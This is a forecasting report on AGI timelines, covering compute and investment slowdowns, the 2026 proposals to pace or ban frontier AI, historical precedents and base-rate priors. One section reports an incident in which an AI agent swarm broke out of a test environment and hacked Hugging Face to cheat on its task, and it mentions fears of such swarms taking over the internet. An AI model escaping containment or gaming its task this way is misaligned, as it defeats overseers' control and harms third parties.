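|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 27% | 27% |
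| 2035 | 61% | 41% |
| 2040 | 77% | 50% |

The slowdown moves the median date for AGI from 2033 to 2040 without changing the chance of AGI this decade. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, and should push their forecast back if 2030 passes without it.

Todd wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year instead of threefold, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. That is roughly right if the 50% is their combined growth. If each grows by 50%, the advance would take about seven years, because together they grow 2.25-fold a year.

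The argument ties the chance of AGI too closely to computing power and staff. If AGI depends on a single new idea, a small group might find it during a slump, although the group would still need computers to test it.

### What changed in 2026

Todd's updated argument, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, reflects events up to October 2026. Money is now less of a constraint, because leading AI developers have annualised revenue of about $100 billion, enough to pay for training runs of the size he had expected for 2028.

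The supply of chips has become a tighter constraint. In 2025 most of the world's most advanced chip production, at the Taiwanese company TSMC, still went into mobile phones, so TSMC could make about five times as many AI chips by switching capacity. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by just 20% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year,

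1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

so computing power would grow by about 50% a year. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, he estimates that two years of progress at the old pace might take five to seven.

The spending figures support him too. If the four largest spenders kept increasing their investment by 84% a year, it would rise from about $740 billion in 2026 to $8.5 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of the world's present annual output. They could afford this only if AI were already earning trillions. Spending growth is therefore very likely to slow by then even without a crash, and a severe crash would slow it sooner.

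The acceleration of research at Anthropic is the new evidence that most threatens Todd's conclusion. If AI can replace scarce researchers, workforce growth no longer has to slow. Todd allows for this and gives rough odds of 40% that AI will have transformative effects in the next few years, 30% that this will happen later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He warns that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. On balance, the events of 2026 have made AGI more likely to arrive before the slowdown, but they offer little evidence that computing growth can avoid one.

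### Time horizons with less computing power

A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimates the delay more precisely. In their model, computing power helps in two ways. Developers use some of it to train larger models and the rest to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Computing power and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

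growth of time horizons = constant × growth of computing power

Growth here means doublings per year. If computing power grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth has halved, and time horizons also take twice as long to double.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing growth slows from about 2028, the rule implies that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

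To check the forecasting model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training computation roughly as the rule predicts, but the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the projected delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Because such a slight change in the trend can move the forecast by years, there is good reason not to trust any single date.

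Those dates are already outdated, because time horizons have been growing much faster than the model assumed. On METR's current trend, they would pass a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027, before the projected slowdown, and reach a working year (2,000 hours) in September 2028. If computing growth dropped from fourfold to 1.5-fold at the start of 2028, each doubling of the time horizon would take about a year under the rule, and AI would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030, a delay of nearly two years.

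The recent acceleration also casts doubt on the rule. Time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did when METR introduced the measure, so under the rule, computing growth should have roughly doubled too. But METR found that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If the acceleration comes from AI contributing to research, the rule probably overstates the delay.

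### What could make up for lost investment

According to 80,000 Hours, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, so a company with a fixed number of chips could still build better models. But less computing power means fewer of the experiments that produce these improvements, so better algorithms would soften a slowdown but probably couldn't prevent it.

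AI that does its own research could have a larger effect. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, a level the best public models have now reached. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude an explosion driven by software alone, but they also describe a version of their model in which research labour matters. In that version, with their estimates for OpenAI, if computing growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year, instead of its past 1.6-fold, to keep time horizons growing at the old rate. Human hiring could never achieve this. AI might for a year or two, but Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it could continue.

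Governments could replace some of the investors. In early 2025 China announced a state plan worth one trillion yuan, about $138 billion, and the European Union announced a €200 billion programme, three-quarters of it privately funded. These sums are large for research, but the whole Chinese plan is less than a fifth of what four American companies expect to invest in 2026. Military rivalry could raise government budgets a great deal, and weapons funding has sustained laser fusion for decades. The government funding announced so far could keep AGI research going but could not keep computing power growing at its recent pace.

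Revenue from systems short of AGI may be the best protection against a fall in funding. AI researchers in the 1970s had little to sell, and the expert systems of the 1980s each covered a single subject. Today companies sell the same general models that they hope to turn into AGI. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

Neither earlier boom had revenue close to this scale from general systems, or AI that could do a useful share of AI research. Both had government money, and losing it helped end them. Researchers found better methods in both periods, but they had no general system that became steadily more useful as its algorithms and computers improved.

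Today's revenue depends partly on continued progress, though. Customers pay high prices for the best models partly because cheaper rivals are months behind. If a shortage of computing power slowed the leaders, rivals could catch up and force prices down, leaving the leaders less money for the next round of training. A slowdown that began when investors pulled back could therefore continue even after they were willing to invest again.

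## The 2026 proposals to slow or ban the most advanced AI

A shortage of money could slow work on AGI against the companies' wishes, but in September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted progress to slow down. The same month, two members of Congress proposed banning the most capable systems.

The change followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on their task. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds that warnings from the companies' own staff increased the alarm, above all Jacob Coxon's. He resigned from Anthropic in early September and said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

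### From pacing to a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause pointless when others called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

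Amodei proposed pacing AI progress and was explicit that this did not mean halting it. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

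His main rivals agreed within a day. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that companies could start without waiting for new laws. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right". He had already suggested that competitors examine one another's models before release, as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for a standards body that would test the most advanced models.

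On 30 November Amodei turned his ideas into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Authorities could also block the training or use of a model whose safety did not match its abilities.

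Anthropic delayed the start of its own next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. It will also try a 14-day waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continue.

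Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a much stricter bill shortly before Amodei's first essay. According to Common Dreams, the bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban "superintelligent" programs, which it defines as able to surpass human thinking and resist being shut down. Under that definition, a machine that could do all human intellectual work but didn't resist being shut down might be legal. The bill would therefore end the attempt to build superintelligence but might only delay AGI, unless Congress never set up the regulator or the regulator never finished its rules.

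On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

| Proposal | Effect on the attempt to build AGI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Delays it and sets conditions | Anthropic has adopted parts of it voluntarily |
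| Altman's response | Sets conditions | OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators |
| Musk's review by competitors | Sets conditions | No agreement among the companies |
| Hassabis's standards body | Sets conditions | No body with power over releases |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Delays advanced AI and bans superintelligence | Not law |
| Guterres's global framework | Would probably set conditions | A request, with no treaty |

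The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September. Despite its name, it covers all advanced AI, because Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Nobody can enforce the accord, and its four layers of oversight do not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

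### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. The table gives the median delays from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the project's milestone for fully automated AI research.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
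|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while the company's other research continues delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

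A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *w* days then loses

time lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is 1.5, a 75-day wait loses 25 days. Three models in a row, each with that wait, would mean a loss of 75 days in total, close to Lifland's estimate of two months.

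These delays are far smaller than the differences between forecasters. A person who expects SAR in November 2027 would move the date to January 2028. The estimates come from the model that did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic, so they may be far off. But the delay would have to be many times larger to matter to anyone who expects AGI in the 2040s.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume research only if the talks fail.

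The power to block a model could have a much larger effect than any fixed wait. If regulators demanded proof of safety and nobody could supply it, a condition on AI research would amount to a ban. Amodei clearly doesn't expect this, since he believes careful work can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

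### What researchers and the public want

Before the 2026 proposals, AI researchers were evenly divided between wanting faster and slower progress. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% said faster progress would make them most hopeful about the future, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current pace. These answers don't measure support for legal limits, since a researcher could want slower progress and still oppose a pause. Most respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey opposed halting AGI research.

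There seems to be no comparable survey of researchers since the Hugging Face incident. Some insiders, including Coxon and the colleagues who publicly supported him, are very worried, but people who resign or speak out are not a representative sample of the field.

The American public wanted slower progress before the companies did. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the incident and the companies' appeals, 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% were content with it and 8% wanted it to be faster, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

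Opinion may have changed more than those two figures suggest. Pew reported 16% as not sure, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one of the three main answers. Excluding those who were not sure, 75% told Pew that AI was moving too quickly. Still, there is no sign that the summer's events created the public's concern.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Common Dreams article report the results of three other September polls on what should happen next.

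| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most want it slower, very few want it to stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |

The first two results came from different questions, which may explain why they look inconsistent. Data for Progress tested a specific bill, which combined a temporary pause with a ban on programs whose definition makes them sound dangerous. Someone could easily support that bill without wanting AI development to stop. The result doesn't show that two-thirds of voters would accept a long pause once it affected their jobs, savings or favourite products. Even so, 63% of Republicans supported the bill, so its appeal extended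 beyond its sponsors' political side.

Reuters/Ipsos also asked people to choose between two priorities, and 73% chose ensuring that AI is safe and responsible, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

### Why companies might not slow down

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if both held back but neither wants to hold back alone. Whether the comparison is right depends on what the companies believe about the danger. This table uses invented numbers, where a higher number is a better outcome for one company.

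| The company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it thinks racing is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it thinks racing is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

A company that thinks racing is safe does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only a penalty could change its choice. A company that fears racing is dangerous prefers to slow down if its rival does (a payoff of 3 against 2), so it needs only good evidence that the rival has slowed down, which evaluators inside each company could provide. Amodei and Altman describe the second situation, perhaps sincerely, but their shareholders may be thinking of the first.

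The companies have so far kept releasing new models despite the proposals for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October because of safety concerns. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google also released a new model that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

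Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint, because a company can release what it has already built while delaying the next generation. Anthropic says it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead by doing so. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September. These delays set the companies back, but they lasted weeks or months.

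Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for most of them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay itself is probably real, because Anthropic also mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Some critics doubt the motive behind these proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the company leading AI development should not set its pace. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that keep everyone in their current position. That is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

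Statements of concern can also be short-lived. Musk signed the 2023 open letter asking companies to pause training their largest models for six months, and launched xAI a few months later.

Governments are a larger obstacle to an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The West Point cadets gave David Chalmers a similar answer when he asked whether their government would block such machines. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, which is understandable, since Amodei also wants to keep restricting the chips that China can buy. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but gives neither side a way to check whether the other has slowed down.

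### Technologies that people held back

Supporters of restraint often cite as a precedent research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

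The pause ended because biologists had found precautions they trusted. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 companies could sell insulin made by engineered bacteria. The pause therefore delayed a limited set of experiments by about seven months, and researchers kept their larger ambitions for genetic engineering.

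Amodei's plan resembles this pause more than a ban, but AI would be harder to pause in the same way. The biologists were a small group who depended mostly on public grants, and the first important product was years away, whereas AI companies have investors and billions of dollars in revenue. The biologists could also name the experiments that worried them and contain the organisms in a laboratory. AI researchers have no equally trusted way to contain a system that can write its own software and attack other computers.

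Human reproductive cloning shows that restraint can last much longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, though the United States has no federal ban, so laws alone cannot explain the restraint.

Few people want a cloned child, however, and most attempts to clone an animal fail, so nearly all doctors consider the risk to a baby unacceptable. A country that refuses to clone people gives up no money or military power, so it has no reason to fear that another country will go first. AGI could bring both, and its developers can sell each improvement along the way.

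The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm when he edited the genes of human embryos, and in 2018 he announced the birth of the resulting babies. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race followed. His violation did limited damage because it produced three children and gave no one else an advantage. A company that secretly built AGI could do more damage because it could run many copies at once.

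AI Impacts has looked for other technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to use them. Its candidates include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against a common streptococcus. The bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but American regulators effectively barred the vaccines from the late 1970s until 2005. Katja Grace uses such cases to argue that slowing a valuable technology is fairly common.

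These cases disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. But a list made by searching for restraint can't show how often restraint succeeds. Several also depended on cheap alternatives or weak demand. American electricity companies could burn coal and gas when new reactors became too expensive and controversial, and most of the people a streptococcus vaccine would save live in poor countries. The American retreat from nuclear power also didn't stop other countries from building reactors. France kept building them after American orders collapsed, and China later built dozens.

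On this evidence, temporary delays and safety conditions are much more likely than a lasting ban on AGI. An accident that killed many people could quickly change that by making governments fear the technology more than they fear each other.

A ban on the largest AI models would in one respect be easier to enforce than a ban on human cloning. A small clinic could attempt to clone a person, but leading models need enormous data centres and chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could find the buildings, and governments could control the chips. But enforcement would get harder over time. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a limit on computing power would have to fall a hundredfold in four years to keep out the same systems, and inspectors would have to find steadily smaller data centres.

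## What the cases share, and what they imply for the odds

A ban, a fall in investment or the failure of present methods could interrupt work on AGI. Earlier ambitions give a rough idea of how often such work stops and what restarts it.

| Ambition | Goal stated | Longest lapse | Who paid | What sustained or revived it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computer | Mid-1830s | About 30 years after 1871 | Babbage himself, later IBM and armed forces | Electronics and the Second World War | Working machines in the 1940s |
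| Winged flight | 1799 | About 30 quiet years before the 1840s | Mostly the experimenters | Cheap models and gliders, and published results | First powered flights in 1903 |
| Fusion power | By 1951 | None | Governments, and recently investors | Prestige, weapons research and improving results | No power plant yet |
| General machine intelligence | 1955 | None, though it was unfashionable in the 1990s | American defence agencies, later technology companies | Narrower products, then neural networks | People dispute whether AGI exists |
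| Fifth Generation | 1982 | None before it closed | Japan's government | A fixed plan and budget | Closed without reaching its larger aims |
| Cyc | 1984 | None up to 2023 | Companies and American government agencies | A series of new sponsors | A working system, but not a general intelligence |

People worked on the first four goals for about 300 years in total, not counting the lapses. Work lapsed twice, or about once every 150 years. At that rate, the pursuit of AGI would have about a 15% chance of lapsing by the end of 2050. Two lapses are far too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could easily be three times as high. But both lapses came when only a handful of people were doing the work, and both eventually ended. Dozens of groups were pursuing AGI even before ChatGPT, so 15% is probably too high for a complete lapse.

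Programmes ended much more easily than the goals behind them. Langley's project collapsed, DARPA dropped its speech programme and Japan closed the Fifth Generation project, but other people kept working towards the same goals.

Work continued most easily where partial results were valuable, as in gliding and laser fusion but not Babbage's engine. AGI is in a stronger position in this respect than any of the other ambitions, because companies already earn billions of dollars from systems that fall short of it.

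The decisive help often came from outside the field, as with radio valves for computers and light petrol engines for aircraft. Konrad Zuse built a working computer in only about five years, without knowing of Babbage's work. The time since someone first stated a goal is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work has gone into it.

Two older ambitions lasted for centuries without success. Alchemists, including Isaac Newton, tried to turn cheap metals into gold from about the fourth century to the eighteenth, sometimes with money from kings and princes. Their goal was possible, but they could not have reached it by heating and mixing. Physicists turned a minute amount of bismuth into gold in 1980, and they needed a particle accelerator to do it. The other ambition, perpetual motion, is impossible. Since the twelfth century, inventors have proposed wheels that would turn forever, and some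 still do, although physicists established in the mid-nineteenth century that energy cannot come from nothing. If the strongest critics of present AI methods are right, AGI researchers are like the alchemists, pursuing a possible goal by means that cannot reach it.

### Estimating how long the pursuit will last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. Suppose someone comes across it at a random moment in its life. There is a 95% chance that this moment falls within the middle 95% of its life. At the earliest point in that range, one-fortieth of its life has passed, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the latest point, its future is one thirty-ninth as long as its past. Gott (1993) therefore gives a 95% range of

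age / 39 to age × 39

for the time remaining. The pursuit of AGI is about 70 years old, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so it has between 1.8 and 2,730 years left. The same reasoning gives the chance that it lasts at least *t* more years:

*P*(lasts *t* more years) = age / (age + *t*)

That is 50% for another 70 years, and 74% for the 24 years to the end of 2050.

The rule has done well in some tests. In *The Lindy Effect*, Toby Ord (2023) reports that Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted ranges. Of the 313 world leaders then in power, about 94% left office within their predicted ranges.

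Gott's rule assumes that the moment of observation is not special, a condition that *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) states explicitly. This assumption probably fails for AGI, because most people who ask about its future are asking now, during a boom. If the number of people asking doubles every three years until the pursuit ends, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last three years. A typical person asking would then be much closer to the end than Gott's rule implies.

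The answer also depends on whether one measures the ambition or the present commercial effort. The rule gives the ambition, which is 70 years old, a 74% chance of lasting through 2050. It gives the commercial effort a 31% chance if that effort is dated from OpenAI's founding 11 years ago. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) allows that Gott's proposal contains "a grain of truth" but denies that it can predict the future of everything.

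Ord writes about the Lindy effect, which is that the longer some things have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue. A book that has been in print for 300 years, for example, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. The writer Nassim Taleb attributes the effect to such things growing stronger as they survive shocks. Ord shows that it can appear even if nothing grows stronger, as long as some things were sturdier than others from the start.

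Suppose half of all research ambitions are fragile, with a 10% chance of ending each year, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average chance is 5.5% at the start. After 20 years most of the fragile ambitions have ended, and the average among the survivors is 2.2%. After 70 years it is almost exactly 1%, although the chance for each ambition hasn't changed. Someone who doesn't know which kind the AGI ambition is should likewise become more confident that it will last the longer it survives. The cuts of the 1970s and the crash of the late 1980s would probably have ended a fragile ambition.

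Ord also explains why an estimate based on age can be right on average and still be bad. Suppose someone predicts, every year of every person's life, that the person will live for as many more years as they have already lived. Half of these predictions will be too high and half too low. But the method gives a healthy five-year-old five more years and an 80-year-old another 80. Anyone who knows how people age can do much better. Similarly, anyone who knows about AI companies' revenue, debts and legal risks should be able to improve on an estimate based only on the field's age.

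Gott's rule and the Lindy effect estimate how long a pursuit will last, but not its chance of success. A pursuit can end early because it succeeds, as the pursuit of AGI would if AGI arrived in 2030, only four years from now. It can also last a long time and fail. Someone who applied the Lindy effect to alchemy in 1300 would have correctly predicted a long future for it, but would have learned nothing about whether it would produce gold.

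### A starting probability for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to estimate the chance of success from similarly little information. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether AGI exists. The probability this person should give to AGI is a prior, a starting probability to adjust in the light of other evidence. AGI here means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

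Davidson starts from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has not happened in *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next year would be 1 in 72.

This rule starts with too high a probability. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone could have known then that ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. Davidson points out that the same reasoning would lead someone to expect a month-old building to stand for only about another month.

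Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, then in the simplest version of the method the chance after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and 70 failures, next year's chance is 1 in 370, the following year's is 1 in 371 if AGI still hasn't arrived, and so on. To find the chance that ten more years all fail, one multiplies:

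369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Almost everything cancels. The chance of AGI within the next *m* years is therefore

*m* / (369 + *m*)

which is 2.6% for ten years. This table applies the same method to other first-year chances, starting from the end of 2026.

| First-year chance | Chance in 2027 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% | 25% | 51% |
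| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 12% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 6.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

Seventy years of failure make little difference to the estimate of anyone who expected AGI to be hard. An initial estimate of a 1 in 300 chance per year falls only to 1 in 370. This history is therefore a weak argument against AGI arriving soon, and someone who puts the chance very low must have other reasons.

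One objection to treating research as a series of separate attempts is that later steps depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These versions give AGI a much lower chance in the early decades, but after about 50 years their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple version's. One reason is that they include no assumption about how many steps remain.

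### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also treats each 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI as one trial. He estimates that this total has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. On a logarithmic scale, that makes each year of AI research worth about 2.5 ordinary years. The past 70 years then count as 174, and the next ten as 25. The chance of AGI in those ten years is

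25 / (299 + 174 + 25) = 5%

A third option is to count increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Davidson assumes five doublings of computing power are worth as much as one doubling of total research. Research growing at 4.3% a year doubles in about 16.5 years, so each doubling of computing power counts as 3.3 ordinary years.

On his figures, computing power doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. If it has since doubled twice a year, the total is now about 71. This table compares the results for the ten years to the end of 2036, each based on a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

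| What counts as effort | Past effort, in ordinary years | Effort in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research work | 174 | 25 | 5% |
| Computing power, if fourfold growth continues | 233 | 66 | 11% |
| Computing power, if growth drops to 1.5-fold after 2028 | 233 | 29 | 5% |

The last two rows show that even someone who knew nothing about how AI works would halve their estimate of the chance of success if investment fell, because people would try fewer new things.

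In 2021 Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. These are higher than the figures in the table partly because they cover 16 years instead of ten. The estimate for computing power also uses rough comparisons with the brain and with evolution. After combining the methods and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

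### Which cases belong in the comparison

The first-year chance influences these results most. It comes from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AGI to give a starting point. Davidson uses four such classes and considers the evidence from each fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

For this class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his study, lists successes such as antibiotics, electrification and the standard model of particle physics. They took 78 years on average. Because the examples were chosen for having succeeded, the supplement divides the first-year chance by three. This correction and other reasons for caution lead to a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century of sustained work.

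The list has another bias, which the supplement does not mention. It counts flight from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, and computers from the first general-purpose digital machine in 1945 to the point when three billion people were using the internet. Both counts leave out nearly all of the century before anyone had a working machine, which is the period most like the search for AGI. Davidson's reviewers suggested counting from Babbage to Turing and from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers instead. They also proposed a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

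The choice of cases makes a large difference to the odds. The pursuits of the general-purpose computer, the aeroplane and fusion power total about 290 years, including lapses, and produced two successes, or one every 145 years. Including alchemy and perpetual motion adds roughly 2,100 years and no successes, which lowers the rate to about one in 1,200 years. If these rates are used as the chance of success in the first year of pursuit, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 4.5% at the higher rate and 0.8% at the lower.

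The higher figure is probably fairer. Alchemists were few, worked largely in secret and had no reliable measure of progress, so a year of alchemy represents much less effort than a year of modern research. But leaving alchemy out because it failed would bring back the bias that the supplement is meant to correct. People must also have abandoned many ambitions so early that no history mentions them. Counting those would lower the rate further, though they have little in common with a field in which thousands of researchers have worked for decades.

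Davidson's best data concern mathematical conjectures, the case he considers least similar to AGI. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians settled them. According to the fitted curve, half of them took longer than about 117 years, so each unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Bergal warns that this sample has biases too. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, and a conjecture may become famous because it is hard.

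### What the prior leaves out

The rate from that last reference class is now out of date. At 1 in 170, mathematicians would settle about one conjecture a year from a list of 170. In 2026 AI settled several famous problems within months of one another. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, as Physics World reports, disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. AI also refuted the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which implied that if a formula for moving every point in space passes a certain test, it never sends two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) describes the counterexample found with AI, a formula that passes the test but sends three points to the same place.

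The change was also fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), many mathematicians dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful until July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Less than a year later, Physics World reports, an amateur gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years, and it solved the problem with an approach they had not tried. A forecaster who relied only on the historical rate would not have predicted such rapid progress.

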